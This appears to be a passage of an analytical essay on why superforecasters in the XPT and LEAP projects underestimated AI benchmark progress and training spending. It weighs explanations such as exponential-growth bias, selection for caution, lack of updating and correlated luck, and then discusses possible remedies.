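People also tend to greatly underestimate exponential growth when they extend it by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants exponential growth as numbers or graphs and asked them to predict later values. Often two thirds of participants gave estimates below 10% of the correct answer. The errors were larger for faster growth, and neither everyday experience of growing quantities nor an explanation of exponential growth improved the estimates.

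When asked for the worried side's best arguments, one sceptic in FRI's project said that exponential growth is hard to model. But this difficulty affects people who judge by eye, and many XPT forecasters did the calculation. The team that worked out 382 and 9,768 understood what continued exponential growth would mean. Those who gave lower forecasts did so because they doubted that the growth would continue.

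The 2026 time-horizon forecast looks similar, with the superforecasters' median implying much slower growth than METR's trend. Participants may not have calculated a doubling time, so reliance on intuition could partly explain the low forecast. But they expected progress to slow further after 2026, which suggests that they also doubted the trend.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated growth. In the Metaculus tournament, they expected the number of new papers on language processing to keep growing exponentially, but it did not. Poor intuition for exponential growth therefore probably matters more for the general public than for superforecasters, who have the time and skill to calculate.

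### Skill selected on questions where little changes

Some critics think the way researchers choose superforecasters partly explains their low AI forecasts. In a geopolitical tournament, most dramatic events don't happen before the deadline, so people who lean toward the status quo do well and may become superforecasters partly for that reason.

Suppose a tournament consists of events that each have a 10% chance of happening. A cautious forecaster always halves the true odds of change and says 5.3%. A bold one doubles them and says 18.2%. A forecaster's expected Brier score is higher than the best possible score by the square of the gap between the stated and true probabilities:

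cautious: (0.100 − 0.053)² ≈ 0.002

bold: (0.182 − 0.100)² ≈ 0.007.

The tournament will usually rank the cautious forecaster higher. Now suppose both move to a field where each event has a 60% chance. With the same habits, the cautious forecaster says 42.9% and the bold one says 75%:

cautious: (0.600 − 0.429)² ≈ 0.029

bold: (0.750 − 0.600)² ≈ 0.023.

The bold forecaster now does better, although neither forecaster has changed. Selecting forecasters can therefore favour a habit that is nearly harmless in one field but hurts their accuracy in another.

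This argument shows only that selection could have caused the errors. Superforecasters' advantage in the original tournament came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and caution alone can't do that. If selection had favored people with a fixed disposition toward caution, superforecasters should also have stayed more cautious than experts. But in 2026 they forecast slightly faster progress than LEAP's experts did on the time horizon, AGI and ForecastBench. That counts strongly against a fixed disposition, although both groups may still have a weaker tendency to expect trends to slow.

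Reciprocal scoring, the XPT's reward for predicting other participants' forecasts, may have strengthened any shared caution about the distant future. Hadshar reports that superforecasters did better at it than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting one another. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. They may have been better forecasters, or they may simply have known what their colleagues thought. Reciprocal scoring didn't apply to the benchmark forecasts for 2024.

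### Too little time and no updating

XPT participants had dozens of questions and little time for each, which may be why some missed Minerva at first. But lack of time doesn't explain why superforecasters did worse than experts, because superforecasters usually spend longer. In FRI's 2023 project, the median sceptic worked two and a half times as many hours as the median worried participant. In LEAP, superforecasters spend about twice as long on each survey as experts do.

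More time also did little to change views about risk. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that the two sides would have agreed even after 1,000 hours. But he was talking about long-term risk, where there are few facts to look up. On a benchmark question, spending ten minutes finding the current record may help a forecaster more than weeks of debate.

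XPT forecasters also couldn't update their answers after October 2022. In the original tournament, superforecasters had updated often, and much of their accuracy depended on it. Forecasting two years ahead without updating leads to larger errors, but unbiased forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low. The XPT's rules therefore help explain the size of the errors, but not why all four AI forecasts were too low.

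### Bad luck on linked questions

One possible defense of the superforecasters is that they were unlucky only once, since a single unexpected advance in language models could have made all four of their XPT forecasts too low.

The spending forecasts weaken this defence. More money for training tends to raise scores on many benchmarks, so forecasters who expect too little spending will underestimate all of them together. This supports the claim that the errors had a common cause, but part of that cause was a mistaken forecast of companies' budgets. GPT-4's training run had already finished, so later luck can't explain the error in the spending forecast. Forecasters couldn't have known the run's exact cost, but they could have allowed for large unannounced projects.

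Luck is also a poorer explanation for the errors made after 2022. By 2025, forecasters had seen language models improve much faster than expected. Yet on some benchmarks, AI passed the 2030 median forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters and experts within about a year. These later results aren't fully independent of the earlier ones, because they come from the same line of technology. But forecasters who knew about the first surprise had reason to give higher medians and wider ranges the second time.

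### How superforecasters defend their approach

Sceptics in FRI's project mostly defended their caution by saying that the world is complicated. One said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Others argued that extinction would require many separate steps, and that people and governments would react if AI became dangerous. These arguments are about AI's effects on the world, so they can be right even though the benchmark forecasts were wrong.

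Another sceptic argued that new technology spreads slowly, and that anything widely used in 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. Their examples were virtual-reality headsets and household robots. The rule suits manufactured products better than software, which a company can release to millions of people on the same day.

Several sceptics also objected to being seen as unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. They understood the criticism of their methods but did not find it convincing. When asked for the other side's best arguments, one answered that the sceptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines". According to Rosenberg and colleagues, a demonstration of dangerous abilities in a real system would change the sceptics' minds.

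Forecasters who wait for a demonstration before raising their estimates will correctly dismiss most false alarms, but they will update late whenever the technology does move fast.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to show forecasters the trend before they answer, but early experiments were discouraging. Wagenaar and Sagaria's explanations didn't help, and Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that people didn't extrapolate exponential series any better when given more data points.

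Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic had better results. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans gave higher estimates of the virus's growth after the researchers told them to avoid the bias. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people made smaller errors when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates.

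These experiments all studied people who misjudge what a trend implies, so their findings may not help superforecasters who understand the trend but expect it to end. A record of how often similar trends have continued might help those forecasters more. Organisers also need to keep the figures current, since an outdated starting number caused about half of the error in AI Digest's revenue forecast. They could easily test whether showing the trend changes forecasts by giving half of a panel only the latest score and the other half the trend in log-odds.

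FRI has already tried pairing superforecasters with experts. Months of discussion in the XPT and eight weeks in the 2023 project hardly changed either group's view of AI risk. Pairing may work better on factual questions, since the superforecasters raised their MATH forecast sharply during the tournament. But they could have learned about the new MATH score without an expert's help, and the XPT had no comparison group that worked alone throughout.

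In the 2023 project, the most informative crux for the typical sceptic was whether other superforecasters had become more worried about AI. A similar change among AI safety researchers would have given the typical sceptic no information. Superforecasters who have studied AI might therefore persuade their colleagues more easily than outside specialists would, though FRI did not test this.

Organisers can also average the groups' forecasts, which doesn't require anyone to agree. On the Olympiad question, averaging 2.3% and 8.6% gives about 5.5%, which is better than the superforecasters' forecast but worse than the experts'. For hydrogen, averaging the two medians gives $4.00 per kilogram, which is better than the experts' forecast but worse than the superforecasters'. Averaging avoids relying entirely on the less accurate group, but it doesn't help when both groups are wrong in the same direction.

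Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI systems. This could reduce mistakes caused by missing information, because an AI system can quickly find the latest scores and calculate several trends. It would help less if the system had learned the same caution from human forecasts.

Another approach is to select forecasters for their accuracy on AI questions, which would address the criticism that geopolitical tournaments reward the wrong habits. But reliably identifying the best forecasters takes about 100 questions, and AI questions asked in the same year tend to have linked outcomes. A contest held during a boom might mostly select people who always expect fast progress, just as a geopolitical contest might select people who expect little change.

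Forecasters can also predict the inputs to progress separately and then combine them, and the XPT allows a partial test of this approach. Hadshar entered the superforecasters' estimates of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model and left most of its other inputs unchanged. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked superforecasters directly in a survey after the tournament, their median was 3.75%. With the experts' estimates, the model gave 65%, while the experts' median when asked directly was 16%.

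Some of this gap comes from different definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year, while Epoch's model estimates when AI could match humans at a transformative task. A forecaster could expect AI to match humans at such a task without expecting output to grow that fast. The superforecasters may also have rejected other parts of the model, so the 53% is not a better estimate of what they believed.

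But their direct answers also varied with the question. They gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI existed by 2050, and 75% by 2100. Interpolating linearly between these gives about 43% for 2070. After the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but that question used a different definition and offered no reward for accuracy. Forecasting the inputs can expose such differences and help forecasters see which assumptions they need to examine.

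A forecast built from inputs can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low, so any estimate built on it would have been too low as well. But forecasters can check inputs early. Hadshar found that growth in spending explained more of the difference between the model's results than any other input. By the end of 2023, the leaked cost of GPT-4 was public, and it was almost twice the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024. Anyone still relying on the superforecasters' MATH and MMLU forecasts could have raised them a year before those questions resolved.
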